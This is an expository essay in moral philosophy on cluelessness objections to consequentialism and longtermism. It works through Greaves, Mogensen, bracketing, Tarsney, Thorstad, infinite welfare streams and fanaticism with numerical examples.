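In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, a century before the birth of Christ. The bandit has killed everyone in a village except one pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. Lenman then supposes that Hitler was among her descendants. If actual consequences determine what is right, perhaps the bandit should have killed her too, even though sparing her seems decent.

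Lenman thinks we can foresee only a tiny fraction of the effects of almost any important act, because it changes who is born later. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* lay out the rest of the argument. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we or anyone else acted rightly. Hitler changed who was born on an enormous scale by starting the Holocaust, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether he acted wrongly. On this argument, consequentialism must be false, because we know that he did.

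Utilitarians can reply that acts should be judged by their expected consequences. Someone who considers helping an old lady across the road can invent a story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. In an equally plausible story, the dictator comes to power because nobody helped her. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that we should give both stories the same probability, since we have no more reason to believe one than the other. The two stories then cancel when we compare the acts, as does every other pair of this kind. The unforeseen effects therefore add zero to the difference in expected value, however large they turn out to be.

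This reply relies on a principle of indifference, under which we give equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman and others reject the principle because it leads to contradictions. Suppose I am about to take a book from my shelf and you know nothing about the colour of its cover. The probability of red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one fifth if they are red, blue, green, yellow and some other colour.

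Greaves answers that the example refutes only an unrestricted principle. We all give heads a probability of one half when we know nothing about a coin, and medical statisticians often start from "flat" probabilities before they see a trial's results. She admits that nobody knows how to state the correct restricted principle, but thinks that the case of the old lady clearly falls under it. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), is less hopeful about defending the principle on its own, but argues that all practical reasoning would collapse without it. If she is right, Lenman's objection also affects people who reject consequentialism but still care whether their acts do good.

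Lenman also thought it sophistry to treat two cases alike just because remote effects count for zero in both. In one, we know that an act will have no important remote effects. In the other, we know that they will be massive but have no idea whether they will be good or bad. The cases do differ, and in the second we should want more information very badly. But if we can't get any, it is hard to see how our ignorance counts against helping. It also doesn't weaken the reason to help, since, as MIT OpenCourseWare puts it, a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

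Joanna Burch-Brown offers a statistical reply in *Clues for Consequentialists*. She argues that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we have good reason to adopt strategies based on them, even though we can't trace the effects of a single act. This is persuasive for effects that people have had time to observe, but less so for effects in 200 years, because we have few records of what actions led to over such long periods.

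### Reasons on both sides

The stories about the old lady cancel because they are mirror images. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless. She is more worried about complex cluelessness, where we have specific reasons to think one act's unforeseen effects would be much better than another's, other reasons to think they would be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other.

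Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that hands out insecticide-treated bed nets. In a talk on the same argument, she supposed that a $3,000 donation saves one child, who lives another 60 years. That is $50 per year of life, which is very cheap. But the donation has other effects, and she thought their total, whether good or bad, was almost certain to be larger than the value of 60 good years.

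The most obvious remote effect of saving a child's life is on population. The child may grow up and have children. But parents tend to have fewer children when more of them survive, so it isn't clear whether saving children makes the population larger in the long run. If it does, we still need to know whether the world has too many people or too few. There are also political effects, since governments may do less if foreigners pay for health services, and citizens may stop demanding that they do more.

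We can't treat these arguments like the two stories about the dictator, because they don't mirror each other. The case that there are too many people might rest on soil and water, and the case that there are too few on how many inventions a larger population makes. No sensible principle requires us to give a claim a probability of one half whenever the arguments about it are inconclusive.

Yim's discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, keeps the distinction and explains it by how robustly an act causes its effects. Flicking a switch lights a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. But if helping the old lady leads to the birth of a boy called Max, it does so only because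 countless other details of that day were exactly as they were. Such fragile effects usually produce simple cluelessness. Our cluelessness is usually complex when we suspect that an act has robust effects but can't tell whether they are good or bad.

Friederich also points out that Greaves's condition for simple cases is too strict. Helping the old lady makes it more likely that the helper will befriend her or fall in love with her son, so the probabilities of unforeseen effects aren't exactly equal. He requires only that we have no reason to expect the effects of one act to be substantially better than those of the other. This weaker condition describes ordinary life more accurately, but it no longer guarantees that the remote effects add exactly zero.

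### A range in place of a number

When the evidence doesn't support any one probability, we could use all the probabilities that it allows. Suppose the evidence about B's late gain is compatible with any chance from 0.02 to 0.2. If the chance is $p$,

$$V(B) = 40 + 1{,}000p,$$

so B is worth between 60 and 240. The break-even chance of 0.06 lies inside the range, so we can't rank B against A's 100.

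This differs from a tie, where adding 10 units to A would make it better than B. Here, B's range is still 60 to 240, so raising A from 100 to 110 makes the two no easier to compare.

Greaves considers three rules for choosing between projects A and B. The most permissive forbids an act only if some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability in the range, so it permits both projects. A stricter rule permits an act only if no alternative beats it on any probability in the range. This rules out both projects and leaves the chooser with nothing permissible to do. On the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either project is permissible. Greaves tentatively prefers the third rule as an explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, since the first two make the choice look much like one between equally good options, which nobody agonises over.

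Mogensen (2019) argues in *Maximal cluelessness* that the permissive rule, known as maximality, is in tension with many of the priority rankings proposed by effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Almost everyone who ranks charities by the good they do puts the Against Malaria Foundation far ahead.

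Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, give the comparison some illustrative numbers. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. For future generations, the outcome is worth −100 if natural resources run out and 50 if they don't. A gift to Make-A-Wish leaves the chance of running out at 30 per cent, so its expected value is

$$1 + 0.3 \times (-100) + 0.7 \times 50 = 6.$$

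A gift to the malaria charity could leave the chance at 30 per cent or raise it to as much as 80 per cent through population growth. The gift's expected value therefore ranges from 15 down to −60. Maximality permits either gift, even though the direct benefit of the bed nets is ten times that of the other gift.

If we can't say whether preventing malaria does more good than harm, we also can't say whether spreading it does more harm than good. Maximality would then seem to permit giving to a charity that spread malaria, which most people would take as a sign that something has gone wrong.

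Sequences of choices also cause trouble. Someone who holds a version of A worth 110 may swap it for B, since we can't rank the two, and may later swap B for the ordinary A, worth 100. Each swap is permissible, but the person ends up 10 worse off. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz avoids this by having people judge whole plans. At the start, they should rule out any plan that ends with 100, because it is worse than keeping 110.

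### Settling on a best estimate

The simplest reply is that everyone must settle on a single probability, however rough. Someone whose best estimate for B's late gain is 0.1 should then choose B. Greaves accepts that this may be right. She also points out that complex cluelessness is everywhere, including when people choose a career or decide whether to have children, and when a government decides whether to go to war. Most people learn to make such choices somewhat arbitrarily, and we would worry about someone who couldn't.

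It is hard to say how the single number should be chosen. The middle of the range is 0.11, which makes B worth 150. Averaging on a scale of ratios, on which 0.02 is as far below 0.06 as 0.18 is above it, gives about 0.063 and makes B worth only 103. If the range had started at 0.01, the first method would have put B at 145 and the second at about 85, which is less than A. Kollin and colleagues think it borders on incoherence to admit that precise probabilities are arbitrary and then insist on precise weights for averaging them.

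The best-estimate view gives an answer, which is useful to people who have to choose, but someone with the same evidence and equally good judgement might reach the opposite one. This may not matter much when choosing a career, but it is more troubling when someone uses the estimate to decide whether to let a child die of malaria.

### What nobody has thought of

Assigning even a range of probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes. Unawareness means not having thought of some of those outcomes, and it seems likely to be severe for effects centuries away.

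Unforeseeable effects are a particular problem for longtermism, roughly the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our acts affect the far future. Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend a strong form of this view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, give the example of a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would probably not have thought of promoting science and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. The worry is that we may be making similar mistakes.

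Greaves and MacAskill give two answers. First, every model leaves out detail, and learning more of it could always change a decision. So could learning any fact we don't know, but we don't usually call a choice irrational because the chooser lacked information. Second, we can add a catch-all outcome, "something we haven't thought of", and give it a probability and a value like any other.

We can try this on project B. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that it leads to something nobody has thought of, that this would be worth $v$ in all, and that A carries no such risk. With B's original value of 140 in the remaining cases,

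$$V(B) = 0.7 \times 140 + 0.3v = 98 + 0.3v.$$

B beats A if $v$ is more than about 7. If the unknown outcome is worth 140, like the rest, B's value doesn't change. If it is worth −100, B drops to 68 and loses. The decision now depends on the value of an outcome we can't describe and on a probability of 30 per cent, which was also a guess.

Anthony DiGiovanni and other critics argued in 2025 that we can't justify any number for $v$, including zero. We have evidence on both sides, whereas zero would be reasonable if we had none. For example, suppose we are evaluating a campaign for cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. The history of large technological projects suggests that unforeseen harms often outweigh unforeseen benefits. But people also notice the dangers of action more readily than those of inaction, so the campaign's undiscovered effects may be better than the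 ones we have listed. We have no principled way to weigh these two considerations, which makes this another case of complex cluelessness.

Kollin and colleagues conclude that knowing we are unaware of some possibilities should make our ranges of probabilities much wider. They object that Greaves and MacAskill treat imprecision as a minor complication. Philosophers of science have a similar problem, since there is no principled way to decide how probable it is that some theory nobody has proposed yet is true.

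The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggested estimating unforeseeable effects from how similar decisions turned out in the past. A company that tests a new drug can't foresee every side effect, but it knows how often earlier drugs caused unexpected harm. This seems a good method where there is a record, but there is hardly any record of effects over thousands of years.

Another answer is to keep options open, so that people who know more can decide later. The usual example is preventing human extinction. DiGiovanni separates the question of whether such a strategy's goal is good, all things considered, from the question of whether a particular intervention advances it. Unforeseen effects can make us wrong about either. The Greaves–MacAskill view that we must act on what we know is still correct, but it leaves $v$ unspecified.

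### Leaving out what we are clueless about

Many people would say that we should give to the malaria charity because we know it saves children, and set aside the arguments about population. Kollin and colleagues develop this view into a theory they call bracketing. Discounting later effects doesn't capture the view, because the problem with the population effects is that we don't know what they are, and some near effects are just as hard to know.

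In the charity example, the malaria charity is better for one child and Make-A-Wish is better for the other. We are clueless about which is better for future generations, so we set those generations aside. Among the remaining people, the comparison favours the malaria charity by 10 to 1.

Bracketing doesn't rank the two projects as they stand. A is better for people now, by 100 to 40, and B is better for people in 200 years, whose expected gain is between 20 and 200. We know which project is better for each group, but we are clueless about whether the later gain outweighs the present loss. Bracketing favours A only if B's late effect might also be harmful. Suppose B could cause a loss of 1,000 as well as a gain of 1,000, each with a probability between 0.02 and 0.2. The expected late effect is then between −180 and 180, so we set it aside and choose A.

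This makes the theory very sensitive to whether the range for B's expected late effect includes zero. If the effect lies between −1 and 200, we ignore it completely and must choose A. If it lies between 1 and 200, we can't ignore it and either project is permissible, though hardly anyone could tell these two situations apart.

Bracketing has two versions. The bottom-up version sets aside each person for whom we can't tell which option is better, but it can recommend an option that is certain to do less good. For example, a council might be choosing between building a bridge and building a school, where the effects depend on whether a factory opens in the town, and nobody can assign even a rough probability to that.

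| | Factory opens | Factory doesn't open |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Ana 1, Ben 10, Cal 0 | Ana 1, Ben 0, Cal 10 |
| School | Ana 0, Ben 0, Cal 20 | Ana 0, Ben 20, Cal 0 |

Ben is better off with the bridge if the factory opens and with the school if it doesn't. For Cal it is the other way round. If we set Ben and Cal aside, only Ana is left, and she is better off with the bridge. But whether or not the factory opens, the school produces 20 units and the bridge only 11.

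The top-down version uses the largest groups about which we aren't clueless. Here that is the whole group of three, so this version favours the school. Kollin and colleagues prefer it because it always agrees with ordinary expected value when one option is better on every probability in the range. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* defends the other version as a person-centred response to cluelessness. On that version, the bridge is better for Ana, and we can't name anyone for whom it is worse. But we know that Ben and Cal together lose 10, and it seems perverse to ignore this because we can't say which of them loses.

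Both versions can also produce circular rankings, as in the following case with two people, where we again know nothing about how likely the event is.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| X | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana 2, Ben 10 |
| Y | Ana 1, Ben 20 | Ana 1, Ben 2 |
| Z | Ana 0, Ben 10 | Ana 0, Ben 20 |

When we compare X with Y, we can't tell which is better for Ben, so we go by what is better for Ana, and X wins. Y beats Z for the same reason. But in either case Z gives Ben more than X does, and his gain is larger than Ana's loss, so Z beats X. Someone who followed these rankings one at a time might pay to exchange X for Z, then Z for Y, then Y for X, and end up with X again and less money.

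Kollin and colleagues block such exchanges by first discarding every plan that involves choosing an option that is worse on ordinary grounds, then applying bracketing only to the plans that remain. This sometimes means choosing against the ranking that bracketing gives for a single pair. They aren't confident that theirs is the best version. For instance, it may not recommend gathering information that would make us less clueless about someone.

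If bracketing is right, it favours helping people soon, because we are usually more clueless about the distant future. Bracketing fits how most people think about charity, but it is much harder to reconcile with Sidgwick's objective, which counts everyone's welfare whether or not we know how to improve it.

### How long an influence lasts

Cluelessness concerns whether we can predict a remote effect at all. A related worry is that, even if we can change the future for the better, later events will undo the change. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models how fast our influence can fade before it is better to help people now. He assumes precise probabilities, total utilitarianism and the maximisation of expected value, so the answer depends only on empirical questions.

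The evidence on forecasting gives some reason for pessimism about predicting remote effects. In Philip Tetlock's studies of political and economic forecasts, experts' accuracy declined towards chance within about five years, though it remained above chance. Tarsney knows of no substantial set of forecasts looking more than a century ahead whose accuracy anyone could check.

Tarsney's model compares two ways to spend $1 million. The first is a health programme in poor countries. At about $3,000 per life saved and 30 healthy years per person, it yields about 10,000 healthy years. The second is an effort to prevent human extinction, for example through research on pandemics. Tarsney counts none of its benefits in the next 1,000 years, so all its value comes from slightly raising the chance that a civilisation exists after that.

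The value of the second option depends on how long the difference lasts. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation anyway, or another intelligent species might evolve and fill the gap if humanity had died out. Tarsney calls these nullifying events, because after either one it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first 1,000 years. If they happen at a rate of $r$ per year, the chance that the difference still exists after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$.

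He considers two futures. In one, humanity stays on Earth and its welfare per year levels off at some constant $v$. If the money raises the chance of survival by $q$, its expected value is

$$\int_0^\infty q\,v\,e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{qv}{r}.$$

This ignores when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which makes little difference unless $r$ is extremely small. For example, suppose civilisation produces 10 billion healthy years of life every year, a million times what the health programme yields, and that $1 million raises the chance of survival by 1 in 100 trillion. Then $qv$ is one hundred-millionth of the programme's value. Preventing extinction is the better use of the money only if nullifying events happen less than once in 100 million years on average. If they happen once in a million years, preventing extinction achieves a hundredth as much as the health programme.

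In the other future, people settle space, moving outwards at a steady speed, so the volume they reach grows with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes that the potential value of civilisation grows in the same way. The integral of $t^3e^{-rt}$ over all future time, where $r$ is the rate of nullifying events, is $6/r^4$, so halving $r$ multiplies the value of this growth by 16. If people stayed on Earth, halving $r$ would only double the value. The result therefore depends heavily on whether humanity settles space.

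We don't know $r$, and this uncertainty helps the case for the far future. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that nullifying events happen once in a million years and a 1 per cent chance that they happen once in 10 billion years. With the Earth-bound figures above, preventing extinction is worth

$$0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 100 \approx 1.01$$

times as much as the health programme. It wins, but almost all its value comes from the unlikely case. Tarsney reaches a similar verdict with his full model. The case for longtermism looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but on some plausible views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical gains, which makes it vulnerable to the charge of fanaticism.

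The model also assumes that the money helps. Friederich argues that serious attempts to improve the distant future are prone to backfire. Reducing the number of nuclear weapons might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research on new pathogens might help someone build a weapon. If $q$ could be negative, a lasting influence also increases the possible harm. Tarsney assumes precise probabilities, which excludes the case in which we can't tell whether $q$ is positive, so his results don't answer Mogensen's argument.

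### How often remote effects settle the matter

A few large decisions may have predictable effects on the distant future even if most don't. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad asks how common such decisions are. Some longtermists think they are very common. Owen Cotton-Barratt has suggested that even choosing what to talk about over dinner should serve goals connected with the far future.

Thorstad concentrates on cases where long-term effects swamp short-term ones, meaning that the best option's expected long-term benefit is larger than the short-term effect of any available option. Project B narrowly fails this test. With a 1-in-10 chance, its expected late gain is 100, which only equals A's short-term benefit, so B is better than A overall only because it also does some good now.

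Thorstad's best candidate for swamping is the Space Guard Survey, which the United States Congress funded to look for dangerous asteroids. For $70 million, it mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. An asteroid of that size hits the Earth about once every 600,000 years. Thorstad supposes that an undetected impact in the next century would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and takes 10 trillion as a low estimate of the number of future lives that extinction would prevent. He estimates that the survey cost about $7 per expected future life saved, compared with several thousand dollars per life for the best ways of saving lives today.

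The $7 doesn't follow from these figures, because it treats one in a million as the overall chance of extinction during the century. If that is the chance of extinction given an impact, we must also multiply by the 1-in-6,000 chance that an impact occurs. The survey then saves about 1,700 expected lives at roughly $42,000 each, which is worse than a good health charity. Swamping returns if the future is larger. With a quadrillion future lives, the cost per life falls to about $420, and some of the estimates of future lives that Thorstad cites are far higher. But even his favourable example depends heavily on how many future people we expect.

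Thorstad describes three features of decisions that make swamping less likely. First, we may be unaware of the options that would do most for the distant future. Second, the chances of long-term benefit and long-term harm may be so similar that they cancel out in expectation. The third feature is rapid diminution, where the probability of a long-term effect falls quickly as the effect gets larger.

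The expected total depends on how quickly the chances fall as the effects get larger. Suppose an act has a 1-in-10 chance of saving 10 future lives, a 1-in-100 chance of saving 100, a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds one expected life, so the total keeps growing as we include larger ones. If the chances for the same numbers of lives are instead 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000 and so on, the possibilities add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total never exceeds about 1.1. A bell curve falls faster still. If an act's long-term effects follow one centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 lives, the chance of saving more than 50 is less than one in a million.

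Thorstad expects the probabilities to fall so fast because, he argues, most acts make no large, lasting difference. He supports this with research on persistence, the study of how far past events still shape societies today. He grants that even trivial acts change who is born, but replies that this need not change how good a future we should expect. His reply fits Greaves's treatment of simple cases.

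He leaves room for remote effects to decide some cases. Extinction would be permanent, and astronomers can count asteroids and estimate how often they strike, so an asteroid survey avoids much of the difficulty. In other cases, he thinks, longtermists must show either that the three features are absent or that the remote effects are large enough to prevail despite them. This seems fair, since anyone who proposes passing over a cheap way of saving lives today should be able to explain why the distant benefit is likely.

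## When the total is infinite or ruled by tiny probabilities

If every act leads to infinite total welfare, no act has the largest total. Suppose humanity never dies out, and compare a future in which every generation has welfare 1 with one in which every generation has welfare 2. Every generation is better off in the second future, but 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 + 2 + 2 + … both grow without limit, so neither total is larger.

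If total welfare is already infinite, saving a life doesn't increase it. Bostrom (2016), in *Infinite ethics*, takes this problem seriously because modern cosmology suggests that the world may well contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare then seems unable to make the world better or worse.

### Running totals

The overtaking rule, which the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed in the 1960s, can compare such futures without discounting later welfare. One stream of welfare is better than another if, from some date onwards, its running total is always larger. The stream 2, 2, 2, … is better than 1, 1, 1, … because its total is larger from the start. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) gives the next pair, in which the better stream starts with the smaller total.

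| Date | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Welfare in Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Running total of X | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
| Running total of Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

X is ahead by 1 from the third date onwards, so X is better.

The overtaking rule can disagree sharply with discounting. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) gives the example of a forest. On one plan, the first ten generations cut little and each have welfare of 0.1, the next ten cut as fast as they can and have 1, and everyone afterwards has 0 because the forest is gone. The running total stops at 11. On the other plan, every generation cuts moderately and has 0.25. The running total passes 11 at the forty-fifth generation and keeps growing, so the overtaking rule favours this plan. Discounting that gives each generation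 10 per cent less weight than the one before favours the first plan, with totals of about 2.9 and 2.5.

The overtaking rule cannot rank some pairs of streams, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Their running totals are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, … and 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, …. The first stream is ahead at every odd date, but they tie at every even date, so neither stays ahead. We could relax the rule to prefer a stream that is sometimes ahead and never behind, which would favour the first. But the second stream is just the first with a 0 added at the start, so the relaxed rule favours having the same sequence of lives start one date earlier. This is uncomfortably close to the preference for early dates that the rule was supposed to avoid.

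### No single number

Perhaps a cleverer formula could give every endless stream a score. Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, explored what several sets of conditions imply for such rankings. One result, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, is that no complete and transitive ranking meets all of these conditions:

- Sensitivity: if welfare rises at one date and falls at none, the stream is better.
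- Equal treatment: exchanging the welfare levels of two dates makes the stream neither better nor worse.
- Continuity: a small enough change in welfare across all dates can't drastically change a stream's place in the ranking.

Continuity is the most technical condition and the easiest to give up. But in 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no numerical function can satisfy the other two conditions, even if welfare at each date can only be 0 or 1.

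For the proof, we label each date with a different fraction between 0 and 1, using every fraction once. For any real number $r$ between 0 and 1, let $L(r)$ be the stream with welfare 1 at the dates whose fractions are below $r$, and 0 elsewhere. Let $H(r)$ be the same stream with one more date raised from 0 to 1. By sensitivity, $H(r)$ scores higher than $L(r)$, which leaves a gap between the two scores.

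For any larger real number $s$, $L(s)$ has a 1 wherever $L(r)$ does, and at infinitely many other dates. $H(r)$ has only one more 1 than $L(r)$. By equal treatment, we can move that 1 to one of those other dates, if necessary, without changing the score. By sensitivity, $L(s)$ then has a higher score than $H(r)$, so the gap for $s$ lies entirely above the gap for $r$. We therefore need a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1. Each gap contains a different fraction, but there are far more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

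Crespo, Núñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2007) extended the result in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, showing that no numerical function can reproduce the overtaking rule either. We could instead rank the streams without scoring them. Complete rankings that meet the first two conditions exist, but Lauwers and William Zame independently proved that nobody can write one down explicitly. Anyone who wants a usable rule, sensitivity and equal treatment must therefore leave some pairs of streams unranked. This seems the least bad choice, and the overtaking rule already leaves some pairs unranked.

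### An infinite universe

Running totals require an order of addition, which dates have but people scattered through an infinite universe don't. Tarsney and Wilkinson therefore start from a more cautious principle, which is to subtract one outcome's welfare from the other's, person by person, and add up the differences. If the sum doesn't depend on the order of addition, its sign determines which outcome is better. For X and Y above, the differences are −1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …, which add up to 1. For the alternating streams, they are 1, −1, 1, −1, …, which have no definite sum.

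They extend this to uncertain choices by also comparing each person's probability of having each level of welfare. If an act changes the prospects of only finitely many people, we can ignore everyone else. Project B is still 40 units better than project A, even if the rest of the universe contains infinite welfare.

Whether our acts have such limited effects depends on physics. The effects of our acts can't spread faster than light, and physicists expect the universe to run down until it can no longer support life as we know it. On some cosmological models, random fluctuations would keep producing minds for ever after that, and our acts might influence which minds appear. But we have no evidence about how, so the probabilities are the same whatever we do.

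It is harder to ignore the possibility that our descendants will create new universes or run infinitely many computations. Reducing the risk of extinction would then slightly raise the chance that infinitely many people exist. If all of them would have welfare 1, raising that chance from 50 to 51 per cent outweighs any finite benefit. If infinitely many would have welfare 1 and infinitely many would have welfare −1, the principle does not rank the two chances. Tarsney and Wilkinson still find totalism more plausible than its rivals, but they accept that we would have good reason to reject it if it left most real choices unranked.

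The ranking can also depend on whether we compare people or dates. Suppose one person lives in each century, with welfare 1 in the first century, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on. Now delay every life by two centuries and make each life 1 unit better. Every person is better off, but each century contains less welfare than before. The first two centuries are empty, the third contains a person at 2 instead of a person at 3, and each later century is also 1 unit lower. Since welfare belongs to people, a utilitarian has good reason to call the change an improvement, but the overtaking rule, applied to centuries, ranks it as a loss.

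### The St Petersburg gamble

The expected value of a gamble can be infinite even when every possible outcome is finite. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, describes a rich donor who tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If this happens on the first toss, the donor pays to vaccinate one child; on the second toss, two children; on the third, four; and so on. The expected number of children is

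$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 2 + \tfrac18 \times 4 + \dots = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \dots = \infty.$$

The donor offers to vaccinate exactly ten children instead. If we maximise expected value, we should take the gamble, though it has a 15 in 16 chance of helping eight children or fewer.

This is a moral version of the St Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle about money. Daniel Bernoulli answered the original in 1738 by pointing out that an extra coin is worth less to someone who is already rich. His answer doesn't help here, because vaccinating the ten-millionth child does as much good as vaccinating the first. The number of children is finite, so the doubling has to stop somewhere. If it stops at about eight million children, the expected number falls to 12.5, which is still more than ten.

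Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the uncapped gamble is also better than any of its possible results. Suppose the coin has landed and the donor is about to vaccinate 1,024 children. A donor who maximises expected value would swap this result for a new gamble, and knows before the first toss that they will want to swap whatever the result.

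Other gambles have no expected value at all, not even an infinite one. The Pasadena game yields 2 units with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, −4 with probability 1/16, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

$$1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \dots$$

In this order the sum is about 0.69. If we take two losses after each gain, the same terms add up to about 0.35, and nothing in the game makes one order correct.

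In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson argues that the real future could be similar. Civilisation might split into clusters so far apart that no single disaster could destroy them all. Life in the clusters might be good or bad, and if they multiply and die out at random, the probabilities of enormous totals fall too slowly for the average to exist. Even a small chance that this model is right would leave every act without an expected value, because mixing such a gamble with well-behaved possibilities doesn't remove the problem. We then couldn't use expected value to show that saving a child is better than doing nothing. Wilkinson finds this absurd and defends a stronger theory that can compare such acts.

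### The argument from repetition

A common defence of expected value appeals to the long run. Zhao imagines an official with 1,000 infected people and two treatments. The risky one has an even chance of saving everyone or nobody, and the safe one is certain to save 400. The risky treatment saves 500 people on average, but many of us would choose the safe one. If officials faced 100 independent outbreaks like this, always choosing the risky treatment would save 50,000 people on average, compared with 40,000 for the safe one. The chance that it would do no better than the safe one is only about 2.8 per cent.

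This doesn't settle what an official who faces one outbreak should do. The law of large numbers concerns the average over many trials, and there may be only one. Even in a long series, the risky treatment could keep failing. Pointing out that this is very unlikely may not persuade cautious people, who give bad results more weight than their probability would suggest.

Instead of identical repetitions, Zhao considers the long series of different choices that a person makes in a lifetime, or that people make collectively. He argues that nearly everyone would prefer us to choose the option with the highest expected value throughout such a series. To the extent that each choice should fit the series we prefer, we should maximise expected value each time. This is a better argument, but someone facing a single momentous choice can still ask why a policy for other choices should apply to it.

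Repeating a gamble also does little to make a very improbable gain likely. If each of the eight billion people alive took a separate one-in-a-trillion gamble, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance that anybody won.

### Fanaticism

Under the formula, a one-in-a-trillion chance of 200 trillion units of welfare is worth 200, twice as much as project A's certain 100. For any sure gain and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure gain. Philosophers call this view fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also includes bad outcomes, so that for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some large enough disaster is worse.

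Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness, and show why it is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then with one for 100 years that works with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for $10^{50{,}000}$ years, but the chance that it works is below 1 in $10^{21}$.

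Anyone who thinks that each trade is an improvement but that the last ticket is worse than the first must deny that "better than" is transitive. They must accept that one ticket can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to accept this. The other options are to accept fanaticism or to hold that, at some point, no increase in the number of years could make up for a tiny drop in probability.

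They have a further argument against stopping the trades. Suppose a rescue has a 10 per cent chance of going ahead, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. We can change it so that, if it goes ahead, it has a 99 per cent chance of saving ten times as many people and a 1 per cent chance of saving one fewer. This seems clearly better. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 changes, we have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving $10^{1003}$ lives and otherwise save no one. If every change was an improvement, a large enough number of lives does outweigh the drop from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

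Accepting fanaticism also causes problems. If a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than 100 years for certain, the same tiny chance of eternal life must be better too. Any chance of an infinite good, however small, would then outweigh any finite good, as in Pascal's wager, where the possibility of heaven is the reason to believe in God. Fanatics must also either accept that some gambles are better than every one of their possible outcomes, or deny that a gamble is at least as good as another whenever it is certain to turn out at least as well. Beckstead and Thomas prove this without assuming expected value, so switching to another theory of risk helps only if that theory rules out fanaticism.

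### A ceiling on value

One way to rule it out is to put an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. For example, let the value of total welfare $x$ be

$$v(x) = \frac{1{,}000\,x}{x + 1{,}000},$$

which approaches 1,000 but never reaches it. A one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize is then worth less than a billionth of a unit. If nobody else exists, project A is worth about 90.9 and project B about 85.6, so A wins.

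Now suppose that a distant civilisation we can never meet has 10,000 units of welfare, which neither project affects. A adds about 0.82 to the value of the whole and B adds about 1.08, so we should fund B instead. Beckstead and Thomas show that every view that avoids fanaticism and keeps transitivity can depend on unaffected people in a similar way, unless it gives distant welfare less weight.

A ceiling doesn't even rule out all long shots. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia are almost sure that its past was also good, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide centuries of horror. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may then be better to help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy is real. A limit on how bad things can get is even harder to believe in, because another year of misery seems no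 less bad however much came before it.

### Ignoring small chances

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that we treat very small probabilities as zero. But nearly any outcome becomes improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Any particular sequence of 40 fair coin tosses has a probability below one in a trillion, yet some sequence must occur. If we ignored every sequence, we would have no outcomes left to evaluate.

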